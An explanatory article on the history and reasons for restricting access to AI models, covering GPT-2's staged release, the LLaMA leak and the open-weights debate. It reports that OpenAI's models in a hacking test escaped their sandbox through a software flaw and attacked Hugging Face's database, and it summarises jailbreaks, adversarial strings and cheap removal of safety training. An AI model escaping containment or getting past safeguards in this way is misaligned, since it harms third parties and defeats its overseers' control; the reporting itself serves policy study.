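# Restricting powerful AI systems to secure facilities and approved users: the history and the reasons

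## How access to an AI model can be restricted, and why

Developers and governments can restrict who may use, copy or change an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers used to publish most of their language models in full. That began to change in 2019, when OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, released its text-writing model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it feared misuse. Some developers have since gone much further, limiting a model to organisations they approve or to their own staff. Advocates of open access think many of these limits do more harm than good, and most of the dispute is about who should hold the large file that contains the model.

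### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A language model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also train it further on their own material, which is called fine-tuning, and so change what it will and won't do.

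A developer can let other people use a model by putting its weights on a public website, which makes the model "open-weight". "Open source" is a stricter term that normally implies the training code is public too. Meta's Llama models are released without their training code and with licence conditions. A developer can instead offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own machines or a cloud provider's. Users then send requests and receive answers over the network, either through a chat page or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests.

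Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, bases an approach to safety on the difference between a model as information, which people can inspect and copy, and a model as a tool, which people can use. A developer who hosts a model lets people use the tool but withholds the information. Shevlane calls this structured access. It requires controls on use, which determine who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain or rebuild the model can leave out the use controls. His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. OpenAI allowed some uses outright, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

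Publishing slightly less information about a model is a poor substitute for controlling access to it. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it without restriction. Shevlane argues that no amount of information would let people do only good things with a model.

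A download is also permanent. The host of a model can watch for abuse, cap the number of requests, ban a user, update the safeguards or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. Websites can delete the file, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined ones will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Nobody can make the holders of old copies install repairs, either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this permanence as a defining feature of open release, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The concession carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese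 company Z.AI, publishes open models itself.

Permanence matters more because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the weights, and further training can undo it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for under $200 of computing. That model is now old, and developers have looked for sturdier methods. The best of them seems to be removing harmful material from the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. It is still uncertain how well any of these methods hold up against real attackers.

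### From a delayed download to no training at all

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open, with data and code included. She argued against classing releases simply as open or closed, because each step toward openness gives up some control in exchange for more outside scrutiny. Many of the later disputes concern the closed end of her scale, so that end needs finer divisions. From mildest to strictest, the measures are staged release, hosted access with safeguards, vetted access, internal deployment, confinement of the weights to a secure facility, and a decision not to train the model. Solaiman puts staged release next to fully closed, but it makes more sense to count it as the mildest measure, since it usually ends with a model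 that anyone can download.

In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions before the strongest one and uses the interval to look for harm. This only gives the developer time. After the last stage, it has no more control than if it had published everything on the first day. The interval can also end early, as it did for Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The company began by hosting the model and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosting began. Size is also a crude basis for restricting access, as Shevlane observes of GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at writing fake news because they were worse at everything.

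Under hosted access with safeguards, the developer keeps the model file but lets nearly anyone use the model. The safeguards include the model's refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts. This arrangement prevents users from altering the model at will and stops a good deal of casual misuse, but users can still get around the safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks. According to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers in tests still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts, although developers' defences had improved during the year.

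Even without the weights, a rival can copy a hosted model by collecting its answers and training a new model on them, which engineers call distillation. In July 2026 senior US officials accused Chinese companies, including the maker of the model Kimi K3, of "stealing" from American models in this way. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cautioned that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own skill.

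Safeguards also hinder honest users, because filters have trouble distinguishing attackers from defenders. After a break-in that same month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, its staff wanted AI help to analyse the attack. The safeguards on proprietary models blocked their requests, so they used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

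Vetted access screens the person as well as the request. The developer or a government approves particular organisations, ties each account to a name and keeps records. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want its model to diagnose patients. The developer could try to remove medicine from the training data, or it could ask applicants what they plan to do and reject those who say diagnosis. Toh and Jain would require vetting for all frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones. Vetting does not stop dishonest or careless approved users from sharing a password or a screen. It also prevents everyone without approval from using the model or checking the developer's claims about it. Vetting works far better for hosted models than for downloaded ones. Solaiman warns that a developer who sends weights only to approved researchers cannot see whether they pass the file on.

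Internal deployment means making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expected that some of the most capable systems might only ever be used this way. Internal deployment prevents customers from misusing or distilling the model, but staff can still misuse it, and the internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public one would. Stix and colleagues worry most about a company that hands its AI research to a model with hidden aims, and about a company that gathers great power before anyone outside notices. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that publicly visible problems often push companies to make improvements, and that this pressure is absent when only employees see the model.

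A secure facility protects the model's weights. Its operator keeps them on isolated, guarded machines and, in the strictest designs, decrypts them only in one small part of the data centre. RAND, an American research institute, grades this kind of protection in five security levels. A secure facility can be combined with any of the hosted arrangements, because users can receive the model's answers without the weights leaving the building, but it does not control what authorised users ask for. It is also hard to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it questioned whether AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers and projected that some remedies, such as securing the supply of hardware, would take years.

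The strictest option is not to train the model. Toh and Jain propose a ceiling above which nobody should build a system under any access regime. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, a bill that would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Not training a model removes the risk that it will leak, but also gives up benefits it might have brought, such as medical cures. A developer who abstains also can't stop a competitor from training a similar model.

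### Four fears

People who defend a restriction usually have one of four dangers in mind, and their arguments become unclear when they shift from one danger to another.

The most familiar reason for restricting access is to prevent misuse by the public, including criminals. The American company Anthropic cited cybersecurity when it limited access to its model Mythos in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. The usual counterargument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools.

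Theft is a separate danger. A state or criminal group that copies the weights can run the model without monitoring and alter it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists in industry and government and asked them to rank what needed doing. The top-ranked item was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, and tamper-proof hardware for weights was also in the top ten. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell related security services.

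Another concern is that a foreign rival could use a powerful model without stealing one. It could pay for access, download a model that an American company has published, or train a comparable model of its own. Transformer argues that advanced models increasingly resemble weapons, so it is bad for the United States if China has better ones. It prefers to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, which would restrict training but not access to American models.

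The fourth danger is the model itself. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. It had been testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and had set them to refuse less than usual. According to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, they exploited a flaw in another vendor's software to reach the internet, then targeted Hugging Face's database for secret information that would help them in the test. At least one of the models reached the internet even though OpenAI had not released it to the public.

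Restrictions therefore have to match the dangers they are meant to prevent. Suppose a developer opens a model only to twenty banks, checks every employee who signs in and logs every request. Even excellent vetting would not stop a spy from copying the weights from the developer's server, because the spy would never have to sign in.

Restricting access can also serve a developer's commercial interests. Many developers earn their money from hosted access, and Shevlane grants that OpenAI had partly commercial reasons for handling GPT-3 as it did. A company's stated fear can be sincere even if the company profits from acting on it, so the profit is a reason to check the fear against evidence rather than dismiss it.

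### The claim for open access

Supporters of open access argue that it spreads benefits, scrutiny and power. A hospital can run an open model on its own premises to keep patient records there, and speakers of a language that big companies neglect can adapt one for themselves. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety work requires, and test a developer's claims. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run such models on their own infrastructure during an attack, an option that mattered to Hugging Face. The broadest argument is about power. Solaiman, who wrote her paper at Hugging Face, describes closed development as a way for a few rich companies to decide how the technology behaves for everyone. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls.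 The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees government limits as the greater danger and expects them to damage innovation and liberty.

Shevlane answers the argument about power by arguing that downloading a model lets a person use it but gives them no say in how anyone else does. He also argues that making a tool equally available doesn't make people equal, since handcuffs are easy to buy but the power to arrest still belongs to the police. To keep companies from deciding alone, he suggests that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. This is a fair answer in principle, but it depends on institutions that did not yet exist when he wrote.

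Both sides also tend to overstate what a download gives people. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. Even a reduced-precision version needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which at about $25,000 each cost some $200,000 before servers. Renting machines is cheaper to start with, and smaller models can run on a personal computer. But the hardware cost of the largest models keeps out many of the researchers whom openness is supposed to help, as well as many amateurs with bad intentions. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of frontier open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors.

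## GPT-2: the language model OpenAI held back in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that it had trained a language model, GPT-2, and would not release the full version. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word, but it could continue almost any opening in a matching style, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might abuse this ability: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

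OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a model about 8% of the full size. The company called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model but hoped that few would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the consequences.

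GPT-2's abilities now look modest. It set records on several language tests in 2019, but it also repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in his blog post *28th May 2024* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could by then retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. Llama 3.1 405B has 270 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. Commentators again drew comparisons with GPT-2 in 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, but the only harm people had feared from GPT-2 was the effect its text might have on readers.

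### Four sizes in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A report on its findings and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

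(OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower figures for the smaller models.)

OpenAI developed this timetable after February, when it withheld the full model and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). It published the 355-million-parameter version then partly because many other groups could already train something similar.

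Also in May, OpenAI began sharing the two larger models with outside partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement, used the model through a secure interface, or both. This was an early form of vetted access. OpenAI found that every agreement took long negotiation and every extra partner made a leak more likely. OpenAI also chose who examined its models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly to avoid the suspicion that researchers stay quiet about bad results for fear of losing access.

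OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. Other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI acknowledged this but said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field an example of a complete staged release, so by the end it was holding the model back more as a demonstration than as protection.

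### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI set out its evidence in a long report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The report covered how convincing GPT-2's text was, how well software could detect it, whether extremists could adapt the model, and whether anyone had misused it. Its lead author, Irene Solaiman, later devised the six-level scale of releases while at Hugging Face.

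Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In an early round, a person picked out the model's better attempts. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged these credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Because the stories were selected by hand, the result reflects GPT-2 at its best, with human help.

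Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The gap between the two largest was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the full model's stories top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million model.

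Many readers noticed errors or missing sources but still rated a story highly because it seemed plausible. In their written comments, some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story. The study used only one news event, and its scores compare the models with each other, not with a genuine article.

OpenAI took the small gap in credibility between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. A weakness in that reasoning is that the larger jump came between 355 and 774 million parameters, and OpenAI had already published the 774-million model in August, before this study was finished. If a developer compares each model only with its previous release, every step can look small even when the total change is large.

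OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, which would still produce many false positives if machine-written text were rare. Suppose that 1% of a million posts come from a machine, and that the detector is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but would also wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Performance also depended heavily on how the model picked its words. Some detectors trained on text produced with one method did no better than chance on text produced with another. Very short texts were harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words.

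Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested fine-tuning by collecting white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings and training a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They gave every copy the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and fed the last sentence of each answer back in to get a longer text. After about 50 outputs per copy, they counted the most distinctive words and checked whether software could sort the texts by ideology, which it largely could. The copies reproduced the vocabulary and usually the positions of their sources, with occasional lapses. For example, the white supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training data had quoted such arguments to rebut them.

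An existing detector also did much worse on these fine-tuned texts, though the sample was small. It still caught a few of them and almost never mislabelled human writing, so the researchers thought it could at least raise suspicion about a particular group. Their experiment showed that extremists with the weights could produce propaganda this way, but not that the propaganda would recruit anyone. Some of the published samples barely make sense.

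OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, but no working code and no cases of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted this discussion, which suggests that a well-publicised warning can attract interest in misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI could learn little from this monitoring about states and organised criminals, who don't plan on public forums. It knew that several governments had experimented with language models and admitted that it could not track such groups well.

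### OpenGPT-2

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted code from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and detect fake news. They followed OpenAI's outline to rebuild the training data, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most standard tests their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

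They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied through a research programme. Slower methods would have been cheaper. They concluded that many people could do the same, so OpenAI's delay could not stop a determined attacker.

That is right about determined attackers, but needing $50,000 and some engineering skill would still have deterred a bored teenager or a small-time spammer. Publishing the replica removed that obstacle. OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model of this size off the internet for about six months, rather than the nine its schedule suggests. The students also relied on code the Grover team had published, so a developer's restraint can fail because of what others share.

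Other people who could have ended the delay chose not to. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter replica and planned to publish it, then changed his mind after talking to researchers. In his *Addendum*, he conceded that his model would have had less impact than the original, but he thought it would still have had some, and that releasing it would undermine his message. OpenAI had no power over any of these people, so its schedule held for as long as it did because they agreed with it, or at least did not object enough to act.

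The students' dataset was still widely used years after the dispute. By early 2023 it was the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Gokaslan said this was because OpenAI never released its own training data or training code. Facebook used the dataset to develop a language model called RoBERTa, and OpenAI then built its 95% detector on RoBERTa.

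### A publicity stunt or a precedent

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. This is the charge that withholding a model is marketing, because calling a product dangerous also advertises its power.

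The coverage was dramatic, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called one headline about an AI "too dangerous to release to the public" overwrought. OpenAI's announcement was more cautious, but it advertised jobs in the same post. But OpenAI also gave outsiders the full model to examine, published results that made its fears look exaggerated, and eventually released the model publicly. None of this settles what its staff intended. The critics have a stronger case when they point out that nobody had shown any real harm. OpenAI's own monitoring found none either, although an effective delay would also have left little harm to find.

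Academic critics also had a more practical complaint. Gokaslan and his co-authors could not tell whether they had filtered their data the same way OpenAI had, because OpenAI had not published the details and several attempts to contact its researchers failed. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research into countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He thought models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting their own output.

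OpenAI replied that it was trying out a norm for later and more powerful models. Jack Clark, then its policy director, argued that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create some because none existed. Such practice can be useful even if GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, and little is lost by withholding a weak model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on similar grounds, arguing that developers would have to get used to considering misuse before publishing. But if developers raise the alarm over models that turn out to be harmless, people may ignore their warnings about a dangerous one.

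Some experts had mixed views of the delay. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought it achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but doubted that it deserved "all the fanfare". His institute had also released a language model, Grover, in stages. Hugging Face withheld some of its models that year too, so the practice spread a little, but Salesforce published its language model CTRL in full, with an analysis of the risks.

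Clark later became more wary of arguing from predicted harms. Looking back on GPT-2 in 2024, when he was at Anthropic, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). He added that governments rarely give back powers. But he stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

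Both sides of the 2019 debate borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" refers to the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan countered that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. The Grover team argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

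Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned whether the comparison holds. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually fix it completely within weeks, and computers install the fix automatically. Many other weaknesses can't be fixed so easily. In 2003, for example, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.

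They thought that misuse of AI would often resemble the case of the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Their example was criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can send out an update that changes this. Telling everyone to distrust what they read is not an easy fix either, since people may stop believing true reports too.

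Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication by comparing how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little from knowledge they would have discovered anyway or lack the skill to use. The people who gain most fall in a "Goldilocks zone" between these extremes, able to apply the work but not to produce it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. GPT-2's technical paper was most useful to people who could afford to train a model, while the weights were most useful to people who could not. Defenders gain only if someone can find an effective countermeasure and spread it at a reasonable cost. Large companies such as Facebook, which would do much of the defending, had less to gain from publication because they employed researchers who could probably have worked out the same techniques themselves.

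Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so research that harms security on balance could still be worth publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard the common argument that publishing does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers would instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, so that they could not use each other as an excuse. This is the most debatable part of the argument, because OpenAI could not decide for the whole field, and two students were enough to undermine its policy. The principle is easier to follow when a model costs so much to train that only a few companies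 could publish a rival, because those companies might agree on a rule.

The detection work also bears on Cohen's claim that defenders need the model itself. The Grover team had reported that a text generator was the best detector of its own writing. But OpenAI found that RoBERTa, which does not generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. OpenAI still needed large numbers of GPT-2 samples to train the detector, but it had published samples from all four sizes in May, six months before it released the full weights. Outside researchers could therefore start building detectors without the full model. However, anyone who downloads a finished detector can also use it to rewrite machine-generated text until the detector no longer flags it.

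## LLaMA: a research-only release that leaked in 2023

By early 2023 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest language models only through chat pages or APIs. Meta instead let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would consider applications case by case from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. Anyone it approved had to accept a non-commercial licence, which Meta hoped would prevent misuse. Because researchers would have their own copies of the weights, Meta had to trust them not to pass them on.

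Meta's reason for releasing LLaMA to researchers was that few of them could afford to train or run large models, which held back work on problems such as bias and invented facts. Meta reported that LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most tests. Training on more text can make up for having fewer parameters, so Meta had trained the two largest versions on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. LLaMA's small size made it cheap to run, both for university departments and for anyone else who obtained a copy.

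### A week from announcement to leak

On 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to the weights. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*). Meta did not say where the leak came from. It acknowledged only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and it stood by its release strategy.

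Meta then asked websites to remove the copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero told users that Meta had called one page hosting a copy an unauthorised distribution of its property. Hugging Face's chief executive also warned people not to upload the weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository whose script downloaded the model from another server. Meta alleged that most copies of the repository infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

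None of this could retrieve the model, because the 4chan link was a torrent. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. The licence probably did more than the takedowns to limit the model's use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in June that no reputable company seemed to be putting LLaMA into commercial products. But a licence deters people whom Meta can identify and sue, so it does little to stop an anonymous spammer.

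Users also made the model easier to run. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's best A100 chip. Storing each weight in 4 bits loses some accuracy but shrinks the largest version to about 33 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter version to less than 7. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. One user got the largest version working on a single A100, and Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Running LLaMA still took some technical skill, and it was much less convenient than ChatGPT because Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation.

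Soon after the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, replied that people had been forecasting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there seemed to be no documented cases. They excluded students cheating and websites filling up with machine-written junk, because the people responsible did not intend harm. This was a narrow definition of malicious use. They were also writing only days after the leak, so their reply was better evidence about earlier models than about LLaMA.

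Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, soon turned LLaMA into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had obtained his copy legitimately. If that is true, Meta's vetting would not have prevented this use even if no approved researcher had leaked the files.

In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said Meta had ended up in the "worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. The leak also damaged trust between companies and academics. Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that published its own open models, thought that ignoring a developer's conditions would make it harder for people to release things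 in future.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg on behalf of the subcommittee they led on privacy, technology and the law (U.S. Senate, 2023). They conceded that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread, and they accused it of apparently failing to meaningfully assess the risks. Their nine questions included how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whether it had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model on Meta's own machines, and whether there was any level of ability or size at which it would not release a model.

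The senators pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison is a little unfair, since ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a raw model that had not been trained to refuse. The senators also reported that criminals had already misused ChatGPT for phishing and financial fraud, so its refusals were not a reliable barrier. Their question about an API was harder to answer, because an API would have kept the weights at Meta and still allowed a good deal of testing, though not research that requires changing the model. Stanford researchers, for example, had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions to create Alpaca.

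Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter, but that week he told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. He gave a fuller defence in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that the LLaMA models were roughly a tenth of the size of the best from OpenAI and Google and nowhere near superintelligence, and that open software tends to be more secure because more people look for its faults. He acknowledged that a model closer to superintelligence would need a lot more thought, and said that Meta had not decided what it would do with one. His argument was about LLaMA's present abilities, so it was not a general case for opening Meta's future models.

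Others objected to the letter more strongly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it the "politics of intimidation", a way of regulating open models by frightening the companies behind them. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk because it was less capable than the leading closed models and not dramatically larger than open ones. EleutherAI had published a model with 20 billion parameters, and a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just released a better one with 40 billion. He concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference. But the Emirati model came out after the leak, so it is weak evidence of what people could do in March. Parameter counts also understate the gap, given how well Meta's smaller models performed.

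After the leak, Meta moved further toward openness. It said it would not give up open research (Fortune, 2023), and a week after the senators' letter VentureBeat relayed a report that the next LLaMA would be available for commercial use. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 free for research and business, as Confino (2023) described in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. Anyone who accepted the licence could download it. Because the licence banned certain uses, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, disputed Meta's use of the term.

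Meta had commercial reasons too. Zuckerberg told Fridman that outside developers would improve Meta's products, and Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, thought Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from rivals.

Llama 2 addressed one of the senators' complaints. Meta trained a chat version to refuse harmful requests, using more than a million human judgements of its answers, some of them specifically about safety. But Meta also published the raw version without that training, so a fraudster could download that instead. Within months, researchers had undone the safety training of the largest chat version. A developer whose model leaks can at least claim that it meant to keep control, but Meta gave up control of Llama 2 on purpose, and academics began to argue about when a developer should be allowed to do that.

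### The case against opening some models

Two months after Llama 2, researchers led by Elizabeth Seger at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, made the best-known academic case for limiting open release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had been good for most software and most AI. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as LLaMA, that people can adapt to many tasks.) But they argued that for some highly capable models they expected in the near future, the danger of extreme harm could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not open these models, at least at first.

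People with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and train it to do new dangerous things, and the developer cannot recall it. A permanent release would matter less if nobody could remove the safeguards. Because people can, and Meta cannot respond by recalling the model once criminals have done so, a developer has to judge a model's worst uses before release, including uses that depend on modifications nobody has tried yet.

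Seger and her co-authors also argued that there were other ways to get the benefits of open release. A developer could give auditors and academics deep access to a model without publishing it, pay outsiders to find faults, or release it in stages. It could also spread control over AI by letting the public take part in decisions about how it develops and uses its models. The main weakness of these alternatives is that outsiders still depend on the developer, which chooses who gets access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and can later withdraw it.

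Work on LLaMA's descendants supported both sides of the debate over open weights. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open weights to search automatically for odd-looking strings of text that made a model ignore its safeguards. They found the strings using Vicuna, a chatbot built from LLaMA, and many of them also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. Open weights had therefore made closed models easier to attack, but had also let academics discover a weakness that the developers of those models needed to know about.

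### Asking for proof of added harm

In February 2024, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and a large group of co-authors published the main reply, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They agreed that developers cannot recall open models or monitor their use, but objected that warnings about misuse rarely compared an open model with what criminals already had. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, estimated in six steps: identify the threat, measure the existing risk, list the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

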